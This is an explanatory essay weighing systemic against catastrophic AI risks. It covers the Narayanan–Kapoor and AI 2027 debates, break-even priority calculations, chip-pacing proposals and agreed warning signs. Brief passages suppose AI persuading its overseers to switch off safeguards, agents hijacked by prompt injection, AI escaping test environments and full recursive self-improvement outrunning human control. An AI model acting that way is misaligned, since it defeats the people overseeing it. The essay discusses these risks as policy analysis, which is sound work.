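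These combinations are probably not equally likely. Forethought expects long timelines to go with slow takeoffs, partly because both would result if AI improvements were difficult and expensive to find. It also expects the fastest feedback loops, which involve only software, to be automated before those that need new chips or factories. If so, most of the probability lies in the short-and-fast and long-and-slow boxes, where the two sides' priorities differ most.

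The right kind of work also depends on who is doing it. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now can do the most to prevent a takeover if AI research is fully automated within a few years. Donors may do more good by planning for about 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. Forethought tentatively suggests that people working on other threats to the long-term future, such as coups, should plan for even later dates.

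### Starting early on a distant danger

If takeoff is fast, a long timeline is a poor reason to leave catastrophic risks for later, because nearly all the preparation has to happen before strong AGI arrives. Suppose strong AGI is 20 years away and learning to align it reliably takes 15 years of research. A society that spent the first ten years only on systemic harms would finish its alignment research five years after strong AGI arrived.

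In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan for a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had an 80% range that ended after 2050. Ord compares a minister who picks whichever date is convenient to a mayor who hears that a local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

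Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, because they would be least ready for it then. But he thinks specialists in AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book about AI risk keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. New research fields take longer. When Ord first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

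But long timelines make some early work useless. By 2035 different companies and governments may be in charge, and the leading AI systems may work differently. A safety rule written for today's models could be obsolete, whereas a trained researcher or a competent regulator could adapt. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Broad Timelines* wrote that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, more so than work aimed at long timelines does if AI arrives sooner. If that is right, uncertainty about the date favours starting with the urgent work, though doing so does not help with projects that need fifteen years.

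### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the break-even calculation, or at least its use in policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an insurer can estimate a probability by counting past car accidents and that a poker player can calculate one from the composition of the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can use neither method.

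They have the same objection to the other numbers in the formula. Nobody knows how much good or harm a restriction on AI would do, or even whether it would do more good than harm. People also disagree about values. Some count extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. A nearly infinite Cf would bring p* close to zero, so even a tiny probability would be enough to put catastrophes first.

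Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A foundation can fund alignment research on a hunch, but a government that bans a model because someone puts the risk at 17% imposes that person's hunch on everyone. They report that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so for this reason.

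Forethought's note is good evidence for their first objection. Two of the people behind it, Mia and Will, separately estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over. For a world where AI research is automated by 2027, Mia gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would hold power, and Will gave 16%. Their overall scores for that world, 0.21 and 0.044, differed almost fivefold. They described many of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and said that working on a different day could easily have changed which timeline came out best.

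But their comparisons differed much less than their scores. Mia thought the future would be about 1.3 times as valuable if automation came by 2035 instead, and Will thought about 1.5 times. The break-even formula also depends only on the relative sizes of its four numbers, since doubling them all leaves p* unchanged. So two people who disagree greatly about the size of every harm may still agree on the order, if they also roughly agree about p.

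Refusing to state a probability does not avoid the problem either, because anyone who puts systemic harms first acts as if the chance of a fast takeoff were below the threshold, whatever the threshold is. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay describes what they see as the median outcome. A median forecast can be right even if there is a 30% chance of something quite different, and with the starting values above, 30% would be enough to reverse the order. Their objection is strongest against using such figures to justify restrictions on other people, and weaker against using them to decide where to work, because a researcher or donor has to choose something.

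### Policies that help in either world

Their alternative is to look for policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. They divide measures for resilience into four groups, and expect the first three to help whatever AI becomes:

- **Protecting society's foundations**, including the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to act**, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
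- **Preparing defences**, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- **Spreading AI widely**, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one. They recommend this group cautiously, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Many of these measures also appear in the joint essay in Asterisk with the AI 2027 authors. Both groups want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. Both would protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should rely on it as the only defence, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear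 weapons or data centres. They also agree that a rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

AI 2027 treats these measures as insufficient because it expresses doubt that control without alignment would work on strong AGI. The two sides can therefore support the same audit law and still disagree about whether it deals with the main danger.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the American government had taken no concrete action even on the points where both camps agree. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, though these commitments are voluntary.

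Reducing uncertainty is useful in either world, and the formula shows how useful it could be. With the starting values and a 17% chance of a fast takeoff, a year of either kind of work averts one unit of harm on average. Someone who first found out which world they were in would avert one unit in the slow world and five in the fast one, or 1.67 on average. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to make gathering evidence a main aim of policy, though the evidence helps only if it arrives in time to be used.

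### Where the two worlds demand opposite policies

Some decisions cannot satisfy both forecasts.

| Decision | If AI is normal technology | If an uncontrollable superintelligence may be near |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful open-weight models | Release them, so that defenders and small companies can use them | Restrict them, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it |
| Number of leading developers | Keep it high, to limit market power and avoid depending on one model | Keep it low, so that governments can watch them all |
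| Regulation | Divide it among several bodies | Put one authority in charge |

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work here, and that policymakers should lean towards openness for now but be ready to change course. But some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. A government that forbids open models now can permit them next year, but it cannot withdraw models people have already downloaded. Restrictions can become permanent too, since a company that has had the market to itself for five years will have money and allies to defend its position. A short delay before releasing an unusually capable model leaves more options open than a ban or an immediate release.

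### Acting on agreed warning signs

Changing course is easier if people decide in advance what would make them do it. In the response-time example, institutions might spend three of their five years noticing the warning and arguing about it, and two putting the remedy into effect. If a law already specified both the warning sign and the remedy, only the last two years would remain, and the response would arrive in time as long as AI advanced no more than five times as fast as it does today.

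People with different forecasts can also agree on such a plan. Someone who thinks the sign will never appear gives up little by agreeing to what happens if it does. But outsiders have to be able to see the sign, and capability might jump first in a model that its developer has not released. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore asks AI companies to publish more about how their research works and what their models can do, as they did more freely until about 2022. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project made a related proposal for verified disclosure of how companies divide their computing power. Others would then have some notice if a company moved most of its chips from serving customers to automated research.

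A government must also be able to carry out the remedy. In July 2026, according to the policy institute IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four domestic options. The first is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models.

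Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want restrictions to say where they would stop, because otherwise each new ability becomes a reason for more government control. A good plan of this sort would therefore also specify when the restrictions end. Warning signs are likely to be disputed, especially by companies that would lose money, so the plan also needs someone with the authority to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

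### Choosing the speed

Both calculations take the speed of AI as given. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed slowing it. Its scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A decade, unlike a year, would be long enough for institutions to respond if they need five years, or even the seven that the EU needs for its AI Act.

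Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that neither country trusts the other:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
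3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Private companies still train and sell models below it.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans, where the project thinks strict security can still contain AI. They use those systems to work on alignment before going further.

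Moving too slowly under the plan also has risks. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips could eventually produce a dangerous system, though by the project's calculations this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would in time let a university-sized computer do the same, and inspectors could not find all of those computers. Alexander concludes that the delay should last a decade or two.

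Slowing AI would help with both kinds of harm. The proposal is meant to reduce mass job losses and the concentration of power as well as loss of control, and it would spread advanced AI across more companies and countries. It combines wide access below the ceiling with tight control at the ceiling, so it does not fit the choice in the table above between openness and central control. Life would still not be normal, since in the scenario AI can do most white-collar jobs in the 2030s and Americans live partly on a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year.

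If governments can choose the speed, p, the chance of a fast takeoff, depends partly on policy. With the starting values, the threshold is 17%, so an agreement that cut p from 30% to 10% would shift priority from catastrophic harms to systemic ones for as long as the agreement held.

It is doubtful that such a limit could be made to hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any such limit to need harsher enforcement as training becomes cheaper. The plan reflects part of that worry, which is why it is meant to be finished within decades. One reader commented under the announcement that a government alarmed enough to sign such a treaty would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving superintelligence in private hands. That would concentrate power in the way the plan is supposed to prevent. However, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that advanced AI depends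 on a very specific supply chain for chips, which gives governments unusual leverage, and that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

If AI advances slowly, the plan's ceiling on capability restricts nobody, because no company reaches it. But governments would still have to track chips, license data centres and inspect private research, which would give them power over companies and researchers. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of the plan really matters, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the inspections would still be in place.

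## Have those who put systemic harms first said what would change their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor have named many developments that would count against their view. Some would be a reason to put catastrophic risks first, while others would mainly shorten their forecast of how long AI will take to change the economy. The most specific answers are in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025, the same month as the original essay. Cotra repeatedly asked Narayanan what evidence would change his mind.

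The table lists the signs in date order and shows how things stood in early December 2026.

| Date | Sign | Can outsiders observe it? | Has it happened? | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI clearly beats trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Yes, in a contest with agreed rules | No agreed verdict | How far AI can surpass people |
| April 2025 | AI clearly beats trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Partly, since a realistic test could harm people | No agreed verdict | The ranking, because control becomes harder |
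| April 2025 | People quickly adopt AI for consequential tasks | Yes | In AI research, but not in most workplaces | The forecast, and the ranking if regulators cannot keep up |
| April 2025 | AI learns messy real-world tasks almost entirely in a laboratory | Partly, since companies keep their training data secret | Not clearly | The forecast, and how much warning people get |
| April 2025 | A general assistant reliably sends emails and books flights by the end of 2026 | Yes | Not by mid-2026 | The forecast |
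| April 2025 | Cyberattackers gain more than defenders as AI improves | Partly | Mixed evidence | The ranking, for misuse |
| April 2025 | A trial shows that AI can guide novices through making a deadly virus | Only with a harmless substitute | No | The ranking, for misuse |
| April 2025 | AI companies give AI broad authority over staff, purchases and money | Only if companies disclose it | Partly, in research | Much of Narayanan's view |
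| September 2025 | A company achieves recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Only if companies disclose it | Not in full | The whole view, which becomes more likely to be wrong |
| November 2025 | Companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade | Disputed | No | The whole view |
| September 2026 | Full RSI runs without people | Only if companies disclose it | No | The ranking, because people could lose control |

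### Forecasting and persuasion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor single out forecasting and persuasion because many hopes and fears about AI depend on them. They think trained people already do both about as well as they can be done. Calculating further ahead can improve a chess program, but it can't help a forecaster foresee a scandal that nobody knows about yet.

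They compare AI with trained people, preferably working in teams and using simple software, so an AI that predicted elections better than the average voter would not prove them wrong. The AI as Normal Technology guide adds that people can keep improving as they get better polls, better training and help from AI.

That makes a contest hard to judge. Suppose a team's forecasts are right 80% of the time without AI and 85% with it, and AI alone also scores 85%. Scott Alexander could say that the people no longer contribute anything, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that AI has not beaten people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated confidence. Unless both sides agree on the rules and the winning margin beforehand, each could claim to have won if the result is close.

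Past forecasts give some reason to doubt that the best forecasters are near the limit of what can be predicted. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario described AI's progress much better, with less information. But these forecasts were about technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers geopolitics, where chance may matter more.

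Persuasion matters more for the ranking. If an AI system could talk its overseers into switching off a safeguard, every form of control that relies on a person would be weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that existing tests require too little of the people being persuaded. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. A better test might resemble the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. Professional testers and an AI would each try to talk employees into breaking a security rule, with the employer's consent and no real loss.

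### Adoption and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor called the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric because regulators might otherwise act too late. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

AI research now looks like an exception to slow adoption. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. This work matters because it shapes models that many people use. Staff still supervise it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that Anthropic has not handed over the decisions. But if adoption is fast in AI research and slow in hospitals, the exception is in the field that matters most for takeoff.

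Narayanan told Cotra that a general assistant good enough that he would want to use it would be "a big shift" if it appeared in 2025 or 2026. When GPT-4 came out, he recalled, everyone expected such assistants within a week. Developers then ran into unreliability, missing context, high costs and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page hijack an agent. If they overcame all these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his evaluation. A reliable agent would also convince him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall.

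The small gains in reliability that Narayanan reported in July 2026 suggest that the assistant he described had not arrived by then.

Programming is a harder case for him. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, as he accepted in his September 2026 note on aisnakeoil, and this change in one application took one to two years. He can answer that programmers check the code before releasing it, so people still supply much of the reliability. He made a similar point in the debate, where he explained that a research agent is more useful than a shopping agent because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase. The distinction is fair, but it makes his "even for one application" offer narrower than it first appears.

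A reliable AI assistant would not by itself be a reason to put catastrophic risks first, because it would also make job losses come sooner. Cotra cared more about transfer, in which an AI trained on games, code and simulations can then do messy tasks in the outside world. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would count against his claim that the world limits how fast AI can learn. Strong transfer would also give people less warning, because a system could leave the laboratory with skills that nobody had watched it acquire.

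He suggested several tests of transfer:

- A company could develop a real skill almost entirely in the laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A model could become fluent in a language from a phrasebook alone, provided that the language was absent from its training data.
- Better reasoning could make up for missing context. Narayanan used to play rock-paper-scissors with new models and let them go first, so he always won. When he asked why he was so good at the game, a model might answer that he could read robot minds.

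The language test shows why such evidence is hard to get. Cotra pointed out that researchers cannot easily prove a model is learning something new when they don't know what its developer trained it on.

### Attackers and novices

Cotra asked whether there is a level of capability at which humanity would be better off not building AI, at least without years of preparation. Narayanan replied that he would believe there is one if improvements in AI helped cyberattackers more than defenders. In that case, he said, people should consider where to slow down.

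He wanted a better measure than counts of flaws and attacks. His model was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran until 2016. Automated systems attacked one another and defended themselves, so defenders had to respond within seconds and protect a whole system continuously. Repeating such a contest with each generation of models would show whether the balance between attack and defence was shifting. The figures on patches and exploited flaws cannot show this as clearly, because they mix the effects of AI with changes in how many people look for flaws and report them.

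On biological weapons, Cotra described a trial in which AI talks randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox, including how to order DNA and get past identity checks. Narayanan would prefer to tighten the checks on materials and customers. When pressed on what to do in the meantime, he said he could accept "some version of a pause" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause could do that only if openly available models were well behind the leading ones.

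He and Kapoor have since argued that open models trail by only months, so his condition for a pause may be impossible to meet even if the trial's result is terrible. That result would still be a reason to change the ranking, because if a pause would not work, the danger is greater and the other defences are more urgent.

### Authority inside AI companies

Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that outsiders saw an AI company's internal records and found that AI there had quickly reached the level of a team leader, handled purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

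Anthropic's September 2026 figures gave outsiders a partial view of this kind but did not change Narayanan's mind. This doesn't show that he ignored his own sign, because the figures fall short of what Cotra described. They show that AI does much of the research under supervision, but they don't cover who controls budgets or staff.

He had not named a threshold, so if 26% is too little, 60% might be too. He now predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no discontinuity. His two positions are consistent only if authority is separate from automation. An AI could write all of a company's code while people chose every project, or it could choose the projects while people still wrote some of the code. By his reasoning, outsiders should watch who decides which experiments get computing power and when a new model is ready to use.

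In the debate, Narayanan also said that slow takeoff was "core to my thinking", along with the gap between capability and adoption. The speed of AI progress matters less in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where the case for slow impact holds however fast methods improve. Evidence of a fast takeoff should therefore affect his views more than a reader of the essay alone would expect.

### Which kind of self-improvement counts

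The September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology told readers not to change their minds because of a breakthrough. But a footnote said that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if a company achieved recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible if "breakthrough" means a better model and "recursive self-improvement" means a change in how companies make models.

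Narayanan was more precise in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*. At one extreme, he said, a company might claim recursive self-improvement (RSI) because a language model had suggested many small changes to its own design and software had kept the ones that worked. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning it resembles the automatic tuning of a model's settings that researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI could replace the creativity of the entire AI research community. He thought it possible that the first kind could soon make models much faster and more efficient, but he saw no direct path from there to humanlike AI or superintelligence.

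In his September 2026 note, he comes closest to giving a condition for changing the ranking. He wrote that more capable AI need not reduce safety, as long as people have enough points to oversee the process and invest enough in understanding and control. He added that this balance "can break" with "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This condition directly concerns human control, whereas most of his other signs concern how fast AI spreads. He also quoted OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.

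Outsiders would have trouble telling when full recursive self-improvement had begun. Narayanan thinks even the top level of Anthropic's automation scale refers only to autonomy in single tasks. The scale doesn't directly measure the further step of an AI building its own successor.

The arrival of strong AGI would be more useful for testing the theory than for deciding when to act. In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed, or no longer be useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, by November 2035. The view could survive if strong AGI arrived more gradually. But they regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and the guide warns that people might not know whether someone had built it, even afterwards. The evidence would also come late. If strong AGI appeared in 2033 and institutions needed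 five years to respond, they should have started in 2028.

### New science before 2029

The joint essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Three mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 have already cast doubt on that prediction, though people played a different part in each.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. An OpenAI model proved that a perfectly smooth flow can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. The version without a force remains open. The 166-page proof used at least about $15 million of computing and built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered in recent years. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked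 on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, disagree about who contributed what.

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A computer checked every step, and independent checks confirmed the result.

Three days later, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. According to Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from people. The three scientists verified, simplified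 and clarified the result.

The algorithm is the closest of the three to independent discovery. People still checked it and wrote it up, but a definition of "independently" that ruled out this kind of help would also rule out most scientists, who work on problems others have posed, build on others' methods and have colleagues check their results. If mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science, the expectation has failed or nearly failed more than two years early.

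Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for science that depends on slow experiments, such as clinical trials, where it is strongest. The proofs are therefore little evidence of how fast hospitals will change. They matter more for misuse, because the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography were also mathematical discoveries.

The failure of this expectation also counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor, who agreed to it because they did not expect strong AGI any time soon. The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", because they thought much faster progress was plausible.

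Narayanan's keynote is open to a similar challenge. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which people connect apparently unrelated fields, though he allowed for counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. Within five months, AI had helped settle two of the most famous problems in mathematics. A model might have done this through very long technical work rather than a surprising connection, and mathematicians will be able to judge which it was as they study the proofs. Narayanan had presented his account of creativity as hypotheses that needed testing.

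### Systems for noticing a change

Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to build some of the tests they call for. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) began as a way to run AI agents through benchmarks more consistently. In September 2025 they planned to turn it into an early-warning system that would detect when agents became capable enough to transform particular fields.

HAL is meant to describe the present rather than predict the future. Its designers consider its thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, so crossing a threshold would give a date from which to measure any delay. If law firms changed little in the ten years after agents crossed the threshold for legal work, that would support the designers' view that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Reorganisation within two years would count heavily against that view.

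Benchmarks cannot easily cover tasks that take days and have no single correct answer. For such tasks, the two researchers and their colleagues use what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task, often only once, and observers record how it went. In the first, agents had to build an app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

Another project tests whether agents can do AI research. The researchers give an agent a few thousand dollars and an open-ended problem that a human team has studied but not yet published. The agent can't find the answer online, and the human team, having spent months on the same question, can judge its work. Narayanan reported in September 2026 that agents had shown limitations in creativity and judgement. He declined to base his argument on this result because developers might soon overcome those limitations.

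*Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows why such evaluations need careful rules. Google said in May that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google did not define what counted as human help or check whether the agents had copied any of the many student operating systems online. Rabanser and colleagues still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

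Measures that both camps accept would be more persuasive than HAL alone. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor met Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and others to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find none. The metrics the two groups later promised would therefore have to cover things they disagree about before strong AGI arrives, such as how far skills transfer out of the laboratory, or how long companies take to use an ability once it is reliable.

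### The charge of moving the tests

Aaronson accuses AI sceptics in general of playing a "shell game" in which they say AI will deserve attention when it solves a great mathematical problem or escapes from a test environment. When it does, he says, they claim everyone expected it and name a harder test. As a check on this habit, he suggests asking what one would have thought of today's news twenty years ago. He says he and his most sceptical colleagues would have treated it as the start of a singularity.

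He does not direct the charge at Narayanan and Kapoor, and it only partly fits them. They accepted from the start that AI's capabilities would probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they did not have to explain away the proofs. Their expectation about new science and Narayanan's remark about Eureka moments are more open to the charge. Narayanan was still discussing the framework in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), which appeared a month after the Navier–Stokes result.

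They had answered a version of the charge in their 2025 essay, which compared solving a benchmark to reaching an apparent summit and finding a higher peak behind it. The Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, guided AI research for decades because people assumed that any machine that passed it could do much else. Language models can now arguably pass it, but they have only weakly met those expectations. Replacing a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing is a normal part of research.

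This is a good reason to retire a benchmark, but anyone who proposes a harder one should say beforehand what passing it would mean. Narayanan did so, at least roughly, in his debate with Cotra. He argued that a worldview can be tested even if no single yes-or-no question captures it. People with different views would agree on a set of indicators, collect the data and judge which view fits better. But the two camps differ in their judgement, and the 2025 essay expresses doubt that evidence will resolve their disagreements. It recommends adversarial collaborations, in which opponents design a study together.

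The guide makes their position look harder to refute than it is. The core thesis is that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to shape the results. The guide calls this "almost tautological" to people who share its picture of how technology affects society. A claim so hard to deny cannot justify putting systemic harms first. That ranking depends on further claims that could turn out to be false, including that people can control highly capable AI without aligning it and that defenders can keep up with attackers.

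Williams makes a milder criticism. He counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that superintelligence will soon transform the world. He finds none of their arguments conclusive, so he thinks they must accept that the other side may be right and give that possibility weight in collective decisions. On that approach, people should shift some effort towards catastrophic risks with each partial sign, without having to wait for a decisive one such as full RSI.

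### What would move everyone else

The other arguments for the same ranking imply different tests. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna claim that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. This suggests that AI should fail at tasks where plausible text is not enough, such as writing a computer-checked proof of an open problem, which a single false step would invalidate. Bender and Hanna could still deny that Claude understands prime numbers, but it no longer follows that AI is too incapable to be dangerous. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors argue from present harms, so no forecast or benchmark would much affect their argument.

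When the AI 2027 team revised its dates, it changed when it expects the danger but not which danger it puts first. A longer-lasting failure of AI agents would challenge its view more. In the joint essay, none of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. But the AI 2027 team expects developers to fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, so an agent that still booked customers to London instead of Paris in 2036 would count against its view.

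Some tests will come much sooner. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but by next year he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

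They also disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. The outcome would not settle whose estimate was better. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two estimates are equally likely to be right, and takes Kokotajlo's as exactly 50%. If no such explosion happens by then, the observer's confidence in Kokotajlo's estimate falls from 50% to 38%, and if one does, it rises to 71%.

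Their disagreement about the odds may not affect their priorities. With the starting values in the break-even calculation, catastrophic risks come first if the chance of a fast takeoff exceeds 17%, and Erdil's estimate is already above that.
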